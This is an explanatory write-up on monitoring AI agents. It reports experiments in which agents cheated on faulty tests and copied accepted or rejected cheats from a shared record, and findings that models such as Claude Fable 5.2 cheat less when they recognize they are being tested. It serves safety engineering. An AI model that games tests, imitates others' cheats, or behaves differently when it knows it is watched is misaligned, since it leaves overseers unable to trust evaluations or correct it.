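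An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and even a rejected cheat may show them how to pass the faulty test. The results support both explanations, since whether a cheat was labeled accepted or rejected made a large difference, but many agents copied rejected cheats.

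Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated.

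After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it already showed the cheat as accepted.

### What this means for a monitor

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheats. If 7% of 1,000 agents cheat, it misses 7 cheats. If one of those enters the shared record and 94% of the agents then cheat, the monitor misses 94, even though it still catches 90%. Its misses are also no longer independent, because one accepted cheat can influence every agent that reads it. A few hundred clean trials with isolated agents therefore can't support a claim about a team.

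Whether cheating spreads depends on how many agents read each submission and on what happens to rejected work. Suppose six agents read each one, and 94% of them cheat after seeing an accepted cheat and 34% after seeing a rejected one. If rejected cheats stay in the record, one cheat leads on average to

6 × (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.34) = 2.4

cheats in the next round, so cheating spreads. If the system deletes rejected cheats before anyone reads them, the average is 6 × 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.56, so an outbreak tends to die out. This is a rough calculation, because it combines rates from different experiments and leaves out agents who cheat unprompted. Vaid didn't test deletion and recommends that future research do so.

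Engineers should calibrate a monitor on whole teams that share graded work, as they would calibrate a radius on encounters with the car that uses it. Vaid also recommends that the system accept work only after it passes hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team. Agents may also adapt to the monitor, so engineers should keep measuring how much it catches after deployment.

### When a model recognizes the test

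Pedestrians adapt after a car reaches the street, but an AI model that recognizes it is being tested can behave differently once in use, starting on the first day. Delaying the test until the model's behavior settles doesn't help.

Conformal prediction requires test cases and real ones to be exchangeable, and they aren't if the model can tell them apart. This does no harm if the model acts the same way in both, but if it behaves better in tests, the measured failure rate will be lower than the real one.

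Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this awareness can grow without anyone training for it. During part of the training of an earlier model, o3, the share of alignment tests in which its written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of training included no alignment tests. These figures include only cases where the model mentioned being tested in writing, so they may miss others.

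peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on behavior. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The task was also one on which the model was known to cheat, so 34% is not its usual rate.

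The example does show how a test can mislead. Suppose engineers want to show that a model cheats in fewer than 10% of runs, and the model can always tell a test from a real task. With these rates, 1,000 tests would give an estimate of 7%, plus or minus about 1.6 percentage points, and the model would pass. In use, it would cheat more than three times as often as the limit allows. More tests would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

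Engineers can check how easy their tests are to recognize by training a classifier to separate them from real tasks. On an equal mix of the two, no classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between tests and real tasks. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the distance is at least 0.6, which is too large for the bound on lost coverage to be useful. An accuracy near 50% is encouraging, but the model may detect a difference that the classifier missed.

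Engineers can also run the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. A large difference, like the one for Fable 5.2, means the test results don't predict how the model behaves in use. The most direct evidence comes from checking a random sample of real work after the model has finished it. The sample represents the rest of that work if the model can't tell which tasks will be checked, but engineers need a new sample when the model, its instructions or the agents around it change.
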